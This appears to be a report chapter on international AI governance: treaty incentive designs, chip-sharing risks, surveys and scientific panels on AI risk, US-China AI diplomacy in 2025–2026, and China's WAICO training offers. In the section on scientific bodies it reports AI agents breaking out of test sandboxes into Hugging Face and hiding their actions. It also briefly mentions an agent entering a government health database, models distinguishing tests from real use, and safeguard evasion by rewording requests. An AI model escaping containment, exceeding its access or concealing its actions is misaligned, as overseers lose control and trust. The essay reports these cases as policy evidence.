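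They would also need permission to sell outsiders any other advanced chips. The draft defines "advanced" chips as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes phone processors and many of the chips in cars. A country with no AI industry might fear that restriction more than the loss of AI chips. Scher and colleagues describe being able to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states" as a positive incentive to join. That response could start with sanctions and escalate to disrupting a country's AI projects, so part of the reward for joining is avoiding measures that the members themselves threaten to take.

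Joining would cost an ordinary member little money, because the states on the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would pay the regular budget. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could take part without signing by declaring itself bound by the agreement and admitting inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

| Proposal | What it offers | To whom | On what condition | Who can withdraw it |
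|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Trade in AI products, and possibly chips and models | Certified countries | Licensing laws and the ability to enforce them | The certifying body, or an exporting government |
| Dennis and colleagues | Computing power, AI services or money | Mainly poorer countries | None, or safety standards, depending on the supplier's motive | Usually the supplier |
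| Scholefield and colleagues | No specific benefit in the treaty itself | Countries that sign | Audits, reporting and pauses | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | The right to buy and own AI chips | Members | Limits on training and research, and continuous inspection | The coalition's technical body, or the United States or China by veto |

### One data centre under two schemes

A middle-income country with no frontier developer might plan a data centre with 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $125 million at 2025 prices. It would use the centre to run software for hospitals and tax offices and to adapt existing models to local languages.

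Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, a country that wanted a data centre large enough to need a licence would have to pass a licensing law. If it had nobody qualified to check the operator, it could ask the International AI Organization to do so, and would not have to build, update and secure its own agency. Its own courts and officials would still have to impose any penalties. It might also have to restrict trade with uncertified countries, even if one of them was its cheapest supplier. Once certified, the country could apply to buy the chips. The data centre could then host any licensed project, including training a frontier model.

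Scher and colleagues' agreement would be much more intrusive. The data centre would be 250 times the size of the largest cluster allowed to operate without monitoring. The government would have to announce the delivery at least 14 days ahead and wait for the coalition's technical body to approve it. It would then have to update a register of its chips at least every 90 days and accept continuous checks on how the operator used them.

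The draft agreement requires approval for training above 10²² operations and bans it above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the first threshold and two years to reach the second. At the same efficiency, 4,000 chips would reach the first in 42 minutes and the second in three days. A country with no frontier developer could therefore break the agreement's central rule within days, which helps explain why the draft requires such close monitoring.

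The country could still do most of what it wanted. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (weight) for each token, or fragment of text. Adapting a model of 70 billion parameters with a billion tokens of local-language text would therefore take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, well below the level that needs approval. Using 100 billion tokens would take about 4 × 10²² operations and require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse.

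If the country stayed out of Trager and colleagues' scheme, it could try to buy chips from another outsider, such as China, if China had not joined. With the United States and China both in Scher and colleagues' coalition, few sellers would remain. But outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries or use existing models over the internet, unless the coalition tightened its rules. The main benefit of membership for this country would therefore be owning its computers instead of renting them. A government that only wanted the hospital software would have little reason to sign, apart from fear of the penalties. If the coalition also banned rentals, the government would have a stronger reason to sign, but its patients would suffer if it still refused.

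### Rewards that could be dangerous

Chips and models offered as rewards could themselves add to the danger, as training from nuclear suppliers may have done.

The usual reply is to offer monitored access instead of hardware or model weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, keep records, limit how fast customers use it and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. It can also offer an older model, or one built for a single task such as reading medical scans. Cloud companies can rent out computing power and withdraw it if a customer starts a forbidden training run.

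Monitored access reduces the danger but does not remove it. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that people could fairly easily word requests to make models produce what their developers had tried to prevent. It is also a poor reward for a government that wants an independent AI industry, because the supplier stays in control.

Sharing AI technology could make a race worse even if nobody misused the technology. Dennis and colleagues cite work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, whose models suggest that sharing technology with a state that is behind can give it a good enough chance of winning to make racing worthwhile. Financial support carries less of this risk, although a government could spend the money on chips.

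Some AI tools are much safer to share, such as those that help to detect new diseases or defend computer networks. Similarly, the United States gives other governments, including China's, data on satellite positions because a collision in orbit could harm everyone. But such benefits are weak inducements to join an agreement, because nobody will believe a supplier's threat to withhold a tool if the supplier is safer when everybody has it.

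### Offers that suppliers can withdraw

The power to cut off access reassures the supplier but worries the recipient. Dennis and colleagues warn that if the supplier broke its promise, a country that had planned around the benefits could end up more dependent and vulnerable than before. A ministry that had moved its tax system onto a foreign model would find it hard to object to the supplier's later demands.

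Suppliers could make their offers more believable by signing binding commitments that state when they may end access and who decides whether a recipient has broken the rules. They could also put money in an account that a third party controls. Dennis and colleagues suggest pooling computing power, as European states pool resources for particle physics at CERN. If many governments owned the facility together, no single supplier could shut out a member. But the host country could still seize it, and the owners would need new chips every few years from the same few companies.

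None of these arrangements would bind a state that became powerful enough to ignore everyone else. If governments expect AI to give one country that much power, they have little reason to accept its promises about what it will share afterwards. They will want something they can keep, such as chips, model weights or a factory, which are the things suppliers most fear handing over.

### A share in the decisions

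Poorer states may see conditional access as coercion. Dennis and colleagues give examples of conditions that would be coercive, such as forbidding a recipient to develop competing models or requiring it to use only the supplier's cloud services, neither of which would make AI safer. A requirement to test dangerous models is easier to defend, but a country might still resent it if it had no part in writing the test.

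One remedy is to give these countries a share in the decisions. Trager and colleagues want a board that includes states with and without frontier developers, as well as technical experts and civil society groups. They point out that the IAEA reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and suggest a similar arrangement for AI, balanced by representation for other countries. They observe that requiring consensus tends in practice to give powerful states more influence, although it seems more equal.

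Scher and colleagues accept much more inequality between countries. The United States and China would each have a veto on the Executive Council, while other countries could join its discussions only by invitation. This would let the coalition change its rules quickly and might be the only arrangement both would accept. But another country that disagreed with a new limit could do little except leave and lose its right to buy chips.

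A vote would not fully protect a country that gets its chips from one of the other voters. The country would be safer if an independent body decided whether it had met the conditions and suppliers had to accept the result. Trager and colleagues propose only the first of these protections. Their certifying body would be separate from the exporters, but an exporter could still refuse to supply a certified country.

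### Why a leading state would pay

Dennis and colleagues argue that leading states could benefit from giving away scarce chips and helping possible competitors, even though they might see little point in it. Sharing could win customers for their companies and diplomatic support for their policies, including export controls against rivals. It could also make the leading states safer if recipients adopted rules that prevented attacks or accidents from spreading across borders.

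These two benefits can conflict, because a supplier can win customers by dropping its conditions. Trager and colleagues point to existing groups of exporting countries whose members agree not to undercut one another, so that a buyer refused by one cannot turn to another. A similar group for AI would need both American and Chinese suppliers, which compete for these markets.

Ordinary commerce may also supply much of what a government could offer. Clare, Manning and Dennis note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of the longer report, that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling rapidly. For now, the rewards that suppliers can withhold are therefore mainly large numbers of advanced chips and the newest models.

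A leading state gains a good deal of security when a country with 4,000 advanced chips accepts inspections, but very little when a country with no data centres does. If suppliers shared AI only for their own safety, most of the benefits would therefore go to countries that could already do some damage, and the poorest would receive the least.

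## Surveys, scientific reports and diplomacy: how far states agree on AI risk

Any AI agreement needs leading states that want one. In the formal models, whether they do depends largely on how dangerous each thinks a race would be. Researchers can't survey cabinets directly, so the evidence comes from surveys of researchers and citizens, scientific reports, and what governments have said and signed. A government can sign a declaration without giving up much, so it reveals more about its beliefs when it makes a real sacrifice for safety.

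### What researchers and citizens believe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent saw a 5 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Other respondents were asked only about this outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so these figures are rough impressions. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply.

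Still, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. Roussel and colleagues used these answers to justify the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe in their model of an AI race.

They also cite American polls. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop it until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The second question mentioned no drawback to waiting, and people might answer differently if told that a rival country could develop superintelligence first.

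Chinese respondents are much more positive than Americans about AI in general. In a 2024 Ipsos poll of adults in 32 countries, 83 per cent in China agreed that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban and educated than the population. The question was also about everyday products, and someone who likes a translation app may still fear an AI-designed virus. The Chinese preference for national rules that Lundgren and Tallberg found concerns who should regulate AI, and is little evidence of how dangerous people think AI is.

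Some senior Chinese scientists share their Western colleagues' fears about AI. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and his Canadian colleague Yoshua Bengio signed a joint statement proposing several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Both men have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, but neither speaks for a government.

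### Two scientific bodies

Bengio leads both of the main international efforts to tell governments what is known about AI risk. The older one, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. About thirty countries, including China, nominated advisers, but the scientists who write the report decide its content.

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, recorded wide disagreement over whether people could lose control of AI. Some experts considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The second edition, in February 2026, described more specific problems. It reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological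 weapon. It also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes testing less reliable. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, serve for three years and do not represent their governments. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

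The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), it included only findings with broad scientific consensus. Even so, it concluded that nobody can guarantee that advanced AI agents, which plan and act on their own, will follow instructions. It also described an "evidence dilemma", quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*, in which solid evidence of a danger may come too late to act on. A fuller report is due in 2027.

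That July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environments and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the break-in in September, as world leaders gathered in New York. According to the panel's summary of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident combined three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

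The panel offered two explanations for what went wrong. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The second, which the panel considered graver, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. A government that accepts the first explanation would ask companies for better security, which costs them little and needs no treaty. Only the second gives a government much reason to limit training. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat its uncertainty about that as a reason to relax.

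The report's caution makes its findings hard to dismiss but less useful to states deciding how much to give up in an agreement. For example, it gives a finance minister no agreed scientific estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Whether such reports change what governments do

In *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989), a study of the agreement to clean up the Mediterranean, the political scientist Peter Haas found that governments supported stronger measures once marine scientists and ecologists had gained influence inside their ministries. Haas called such groups epistemic communities, meaning experts from different countries who understand a problem in the same way and want similar policies. Algeria had first treated pollution control as a rich country's concern, but later became a supporter. However, governments may have hired ecologists because they had already begun to care about the sea.

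The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the obvious model for the UN's AI panel, and its record is mixed. Its first report, in 1990, helped put a climate convention on the agenda, and governments agreed on one two years later. But the convention did not require countries to cut emissions, and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. They might have risen faster without the panel's reports, but thirty years of growing agreement about the science did not stop governments from leaving the cost of cutting emissions to others. Agreement on the science was also not enough to bring China into the ozone treaty.

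Delegates from every member government approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. This is slow and encourages bland wording, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it later. The AI bodies work faster because their scientists keep control of the text, but this also leaves governments free to ignore the result, as the United States did when it withheld support from the second International AI Safety Report.

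Haas's mechanism would also be hard to reproduce because few AI experts work in government. The UN panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The companies that any agreement would restrain hold much of this knowledge. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reports that existing safety tools often rely on the limited test data that companies choose to disclose.

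Even if states agreed that AI poses a danger, they would still not know where that danger begins. This kind of uncertainty prevented cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. Neither AI body has identified a level of capability or computation at which AI becomes unacceptably dangerous.

### Signatures from Bletchley to Delhi

Governments have held four main AI summits since 2023. All of the resulting texts are voluntary.

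| Summit | What the main text was about | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Recognising that advanced AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Working out which levels of risk would be severe | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access to AI and its benefits | Signed | Signed |

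The Bletchley declaration is the best evidence that governments once shared a view of the danger. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed it, but they promised little more than to study the risks and keep discussing them. At Seoul, ministers also agreed to work on thresholds at which a model would pose severe risks, for example by helping people build chemical or biological weapons or by evading human oversight. China attended the Seoul meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement.

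The number of signatories grew as the summits' subject broadened, from about 60 governments and organisations in Paris to more than 80 in Delhi, where economic development had largely replaced catastrophe as the theme. This fits Harstad's explanation of why large treaties are shallow. However, host governments also choose themes that suit them, and France and India had never planned a summit like Bletchley.

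A refusal to sign is hard to interpret because states can refuse for different reasons. Britain and the United States both stayed out of the Paris statement. The British government thought it did too little, complaining that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal with harder questions of national security. The United States disliked the statement's direction, and Vice President Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation.

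### The General Assembly and the Security Council

By September 2026, AI had become a standard subject for heads of government. At that month's UN General Debate, 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. This comparison overstates the trend, because the earlier debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

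A count of mentions also cannot show that the speakers agreed. UN officials picked out control, accountability and fair access as the themes. A government that fears being left without AI wants it to spread more, while one that fears losing control may want it to spread less. The unequal distribution of computing power explains some of this difference. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Many of the other delegations see that concentration as a risk in itself.

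The disagreement was more direct in the Security Council, where France called a meeting on 23 September about the most advanced models. It was the council's first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador took the opposite position. Two days later, the American and Chinese presidents finished a summit in Washington with a bilateral agreement.

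### What the United States and China agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. When President Biden and President Xi met that November, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* notes that both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

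After Trump returned to office, Xi was the first to raise AI, suggesting it in October 2025 as one of several areas in which the two countries could work together. It was unclear how the White House had responded, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025). When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to start a formal dialogue, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed (South China Morning Post, 2026).

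The September summit produced the clearest commitments. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two commitments in nearly the same words. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders signed no formal AI agreement.

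The two accounts differed on terminology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Asked about this, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference is trivial, but it shows that an American account of a meeting can go further than the Chinese one.

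Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting, Yang and Wang (2026) report that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, and that Trump listed "super intelligence" among the areas for closer cooperation. They do not mention military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither government put the military pledge in any written statement after the talks. The pledge therefore has a weaker basis than the nuclear statement of 2024, although it covers far more.

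Its meaning is also uncertain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, then said AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions. The first version would rule out a missile defence system that fires by itself because a person would be too slow, but the second probably would not. Neither version settles what counts as involvement, so an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour could count as involved in each decision without really making any of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

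At the regional summit in Shenzhen on the same trip, Trump called AI "almost completely good", conceded that it had "some bad elements", and opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that he and Xi both want regulations. The two remarks are compatible if Trump accepts understandings between the United States and China but not rules that others help to write. That position would suit an agreement led by the two countries much better than one run by the UN.

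### How much of it operates

| Commitment | American account | Chinese account | State of things by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Established in September, next exchange by November | Agreed in September, next round in November | Begun, according to Bessent |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Not known to be in use |
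| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Bessent expects it | Not mentioned in the reports of the September and November summits | No published arrangements |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Bessent's description | Only a general call for human control of AI | No published text |

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue had begun and that the two governments were still setting up the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government appears to have announced a separate November round of the dialogue, and The Korea Times suggested that "next exchange" might refer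 to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. At the end of November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the military pledge would work.

The Chinese and US armed forces' working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The group deals with military encounters in general, but it has members, a schedule and an agenda. The governments have not made any of these public for the AI channel.

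An incident channel needs a lot of preparation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the hospital were in China and the AI agent belonged to an American company, the company would first have to notice the incident and tell its own government. Officials would then have to decide whether it was serious enough to report, and someone in Beijing would have to receive the warning and believe it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

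Every warning would also reveal that the sender's safeguards had failed, and perhaps what its newest models could do. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between openness and security in arms control, and Triolo expects that whether the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Both governments would benefit from such a channel even if they disagreed completely about AI's long-term dangers, because even a state that feared only mistaken retaliation for an accident would want one. The channel is therefore weak evidence that both see loss of control as a real risk, and it does not restrict what either country's developers may build.

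### Incidents, rivalry and trade interests

The two presidents agreed to hold the talks in May 2026, and the Hugging Face break-in happened in July, so it cannot have prompted the talks, though it may have influenced the form they took. By September officials could cite an attack by AI agents on an outside company. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health database. Triolo considers such unauthorised access a likely trigger for a warning through the new channel.

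In May, before any such incident, American officials were reacting to what new models could do. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent, in an interview about the planned talks, discussed Anthropic's Mythos model and the Treasury's work with large American banks to fix weaknesses in their software. A model's demonstrated ability to break into banks can worry a finance ministry more than a scientist's estimate of extinction risk.

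Bessent also attributed the talks to rivalry, saying that they would probably not be happening if China were ahead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators argued instead that Trump's officials wanted the talks because they feared that China was gaining an advantage, particularly after it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit achieved so little because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. That position resembles the near parity at which several of the formal models predict a race.

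Trade explains the timing of the AI commitments and much of their friendly tone. They came out of the same meetings as tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a two-month extension of the trade truce. China's government also had a pressing reason to please Trump, because the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that China needed to stop such measures from escalating and that Trump was its best hope of doing so. A friendly sentence about AI safety would have helped win his goodwill while requiring little of China.

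But trade does not explain why the leaders chose to discuss AI safety. Xi could have offered more soybean purchases instead, as he had before. The new controls did not stop the meeting either, although China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to them, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Most likely, alarming models and accidents put AI on the agenda, trade kept the leaders meeting often enough to discuss it, and rivalry limited them to promises that required neither side to give up any capability.

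The trade truce expires in January 2027. If trade talks fail and the two governments keep building the incident channel, that will be better evidence of a shared fear than either president's speeches so far.

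## Training and funding offered to states since 2024

Most governments have no frontier AI developer to restrain, and published designs for international AI agreements would attract them with money, training or technology. Some of that help is now on offer, most clearly through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026.

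### What the Shanghai agreement asks of members

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) aims to promote international cooperation on AI and steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. WAICO will also help members exchange technology, align their national strategies and run joint research and education projects, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru. The Kazakh legal news site Zakon.kz reports that it will deal only with civilian AI.

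None of these accounts mentions a duty to test models, report large training runs or admit inspectors. Safety appears only as an aim, though short summaries like these may leave out obligations. The accounts also omit who will pay for the organisation and how much help a member can expect.

The work on technical standards could still lead to a safety duty. Members might agree on a common test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons, which would make dangerous models easier to detect. But they might equally harmonise standards that have no bearing on detecting dangerous models, such as a data format that lets hospitals in two countries exchange records.

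*Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (Kemelova, 2026) describes a planned cluster of data centres in Kazakhstan with a capacity of up to one gigawatt. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a gigawatt could run more than 600,000 H100-class chips. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, that many chips would pass their proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about half an hour. Their draft treaty would put such a site under continuous monitoring, but nothing in the descriptions of WAICO suggests that Kazakhstan would have to disclose how the chips were used.

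Signatories still had to approve the agreement after signing it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to the Standing Committee's published decision, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the then 38 founding members to do so. Tatar-inform reports that Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the date may apply only to the decree. Either way, WAICO had barely begun by early December, and its members had had almost no time to act on their promises.

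### Who joined, and why

Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counted ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia and several Latin American states. A full list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, from the motoring and technology site Supercar Blondie, matches those counts and includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Kenya, Malaysia and South Africa. Kemelova also names Egypt and Qatar, but they are not on the list and would not fit Reuters' totals. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

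None of the 29 founding members was a G7 or EU country, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. The founders included China, one of the two leading AI states, but not the Netherlands or South Korea, whose companies make equipment and memory that advanced chips need. With this membership, the body could share Chinese technology but could not control who gets the best chips.

Kazakhstan's government explained its reasons more fully than most. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, said that countries now compete for talent, computing power and data, and for "the opportunity to help shape international AI rules". Kemelova adds that Kazakhstan hopes to attract investment and has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office. An official note reported by the state news agency Kazinform mentions exchanging good practice and narrowing the technology gap. The note lists safety among the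 organisation's purposes, but not among the benefits Kazakhstan expects for itself.

Kazakhstan's government put the draft out for public comment until 15 July and signed it the next day. It evidently did not expect the comments to change much, which would make sense if the agreement required little of the country. The note also described WAICO as bringing together up to 50 states at that stage. Only 29 signed on 16 July and 38 had signed by November, so some states must have been less eager to join.

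Three weeks before the Shanghai ceremony, Madiyev signed another arrangement in Washington, the AI Opportunity Partnership, according to Казахстанская правда's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). Joining one evidently did not rule out joining the other. Joining both is sensible for a country between large powers, but it weakens each sponsor's leverage, because Kazakhstan could turn to the other if either asked it to accept inspections in return for help.

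Diplomatic ties to China may explain some of the signatures better than any expected benefit. At least nine of the ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic group co-founded by China, have signed. India is the only member not known to have signed, though it is also a developing country with a large need for computing power. Governments that already worked closely with China might have joined whatever it offered.

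The members also include Myanmar and Iran, two of the three countries on FATF's black list. An organisation that chose its members for their willingness to carry out international standards would probably not have started with these two, although the black list concerns money laundering and cannot show how either government would treat a rule about AI.

### What 5,000 training places amount to

On 17 July, the day after the signing, President Xi announced China's most specific offer. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), China will provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. It will also set up AI application centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and promote Mazu, its AI system for warning of dangerous weather, in 30 countries.

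The 5,000 places, or 1,000 a year, are offered to developing countries in general. If the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, shared them equally, each country could train seven or eight people a year. If all the places went to the 37 signatories other than China, each could train about 27 people a year.

That could still matter if some of the places went to officials learning to test AI models. If China reserved a tenth of them for this purpose, each of the 37 could train 13 or 14 officials over five years, enough to staff a small testing office. But China has not announced any such plan, and people trained to build farming apps probably won't go on to inspect data centres.

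The offer is a weak inducement to join WAICO because a country can benefit without joining. Only 13 of the African Union's 55 members are known to have signed, yet the planned centre would serve the whole union. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme has the same weakness because it is open to countries outside the NPT.

It is also hard to credit the training places with the first 29 signatures, because Xi announced the places a day later, though China may well have described them to other governments in private. On the evening of the signing, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told his Pakistani counterpart that WAICO would strengthen capacity building and let developing countries benefit equally from AI (吳, 2026, *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*). Members therefore probably expected some help but may not have known how much.

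China could make later help conditional, but some of these benefits are poorly suited to that. It could bar a country's officials from next year's courses, although it could not take back what earlier trainees had learned. It could also threaten to withdraw a weather system. That threat would be more believable than one to withhold data that prevents satellite collisions, because a flood in Mozambique does not endanger China. But everyone involved would know that cutting off storm warnings over a missing AI testing law would do China serious diplomatic harm.

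### The United Nations: a dialogue and a proposed fund

The UN can gather far more countries. Representatives of 170 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to Donmez (2026). The meeting drew more than 4,000 participants and over 1,500 written submissions, and a second will follow in New York in 2027. Attending costs a government little and does not oblige it to do anything, so the turnout shows interest in AI but little else. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, urged governments that wanted to protect children from AI not to wait for all 193 members to agree on a framework.

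Plans for funding were less advanced. Baerbock said after the opening that a proposed UN fund for AI would not be set up before the General Assembly's next session began in September, and that it was too early to discuss figures. She said the priority would be to make sure technology narrowed the digital divide. In July, a finance minister therefore could not have estimated the value of the UN's offer or compared it with the cost of a new testing office.

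An AI fund could not yet work like the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of meeting particular obligations. Until governments agree on obligations for AI, nobody can say which costs are extra, and the fund can only give ordinary development aid. Such aid may be worthwhile in itself, but it does not secure any restraint from the states that receive it.

Universities and other institutions have begun to organise training among themselves. Members of a Global AI Capacity Development Network held a round table at the Shanghai conference, according to Fudan University's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026). A network like this can share courses and teachers cheaply, but it cannot require anything of governments whose officials attend.

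### Help to use AI and help to control it

Using AI and carrying out safety rules require different resources. People who want to use AI need electricity, internet access, computing power, and engineers who can adapt a model to local languages. To carry out safety rules, a government needs lawyers to draft them, specialists who can test a model, secure computers to test it on, and the authority to stop a company whose model fails the tests. The UN's scientific panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

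| Offer | Published size | What it is for | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's training | 5,000 places over five years | AI skills in developing countries | No condition reported |
| China's regional centres | At least six regional groups; no budget reported | Applying AI | No condition reported |
| Mazu | 30 countries | Weather warnings | No condition reported |
| WAICO | No budget reported | Shared technology, standards and joint projects | An aim |
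| Proposed UN fund | No figure in July 2026 | Narrowing the digital divide | No condition reported |
| SCO support | Voluntary; no sum given | Members' AI investment projects | An aim |

The last row comes from an SCO leaders' text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Members may provide resources for one another's AI projects if they wish, and they intend to develop "safe and responsible AI".

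Every item in the table that has a number helps countries use AI. No item sets aside money for a national AI safety institute or for checking whether a state follows a safety rule. The Multilateral Fund's grants, by contrast, pay for carrying out the ozone treaty.

The two kinds of help overlap. An engineer who has spent a year adapting models will learn to test them faster than a newcomer. But a government still has to create the testing job, pay the salary and let the tester say no to a company it wants to attract. If no rule requires anyone to submit a model, an AI testing office could be as idle as Niger's financial intelligence unit.

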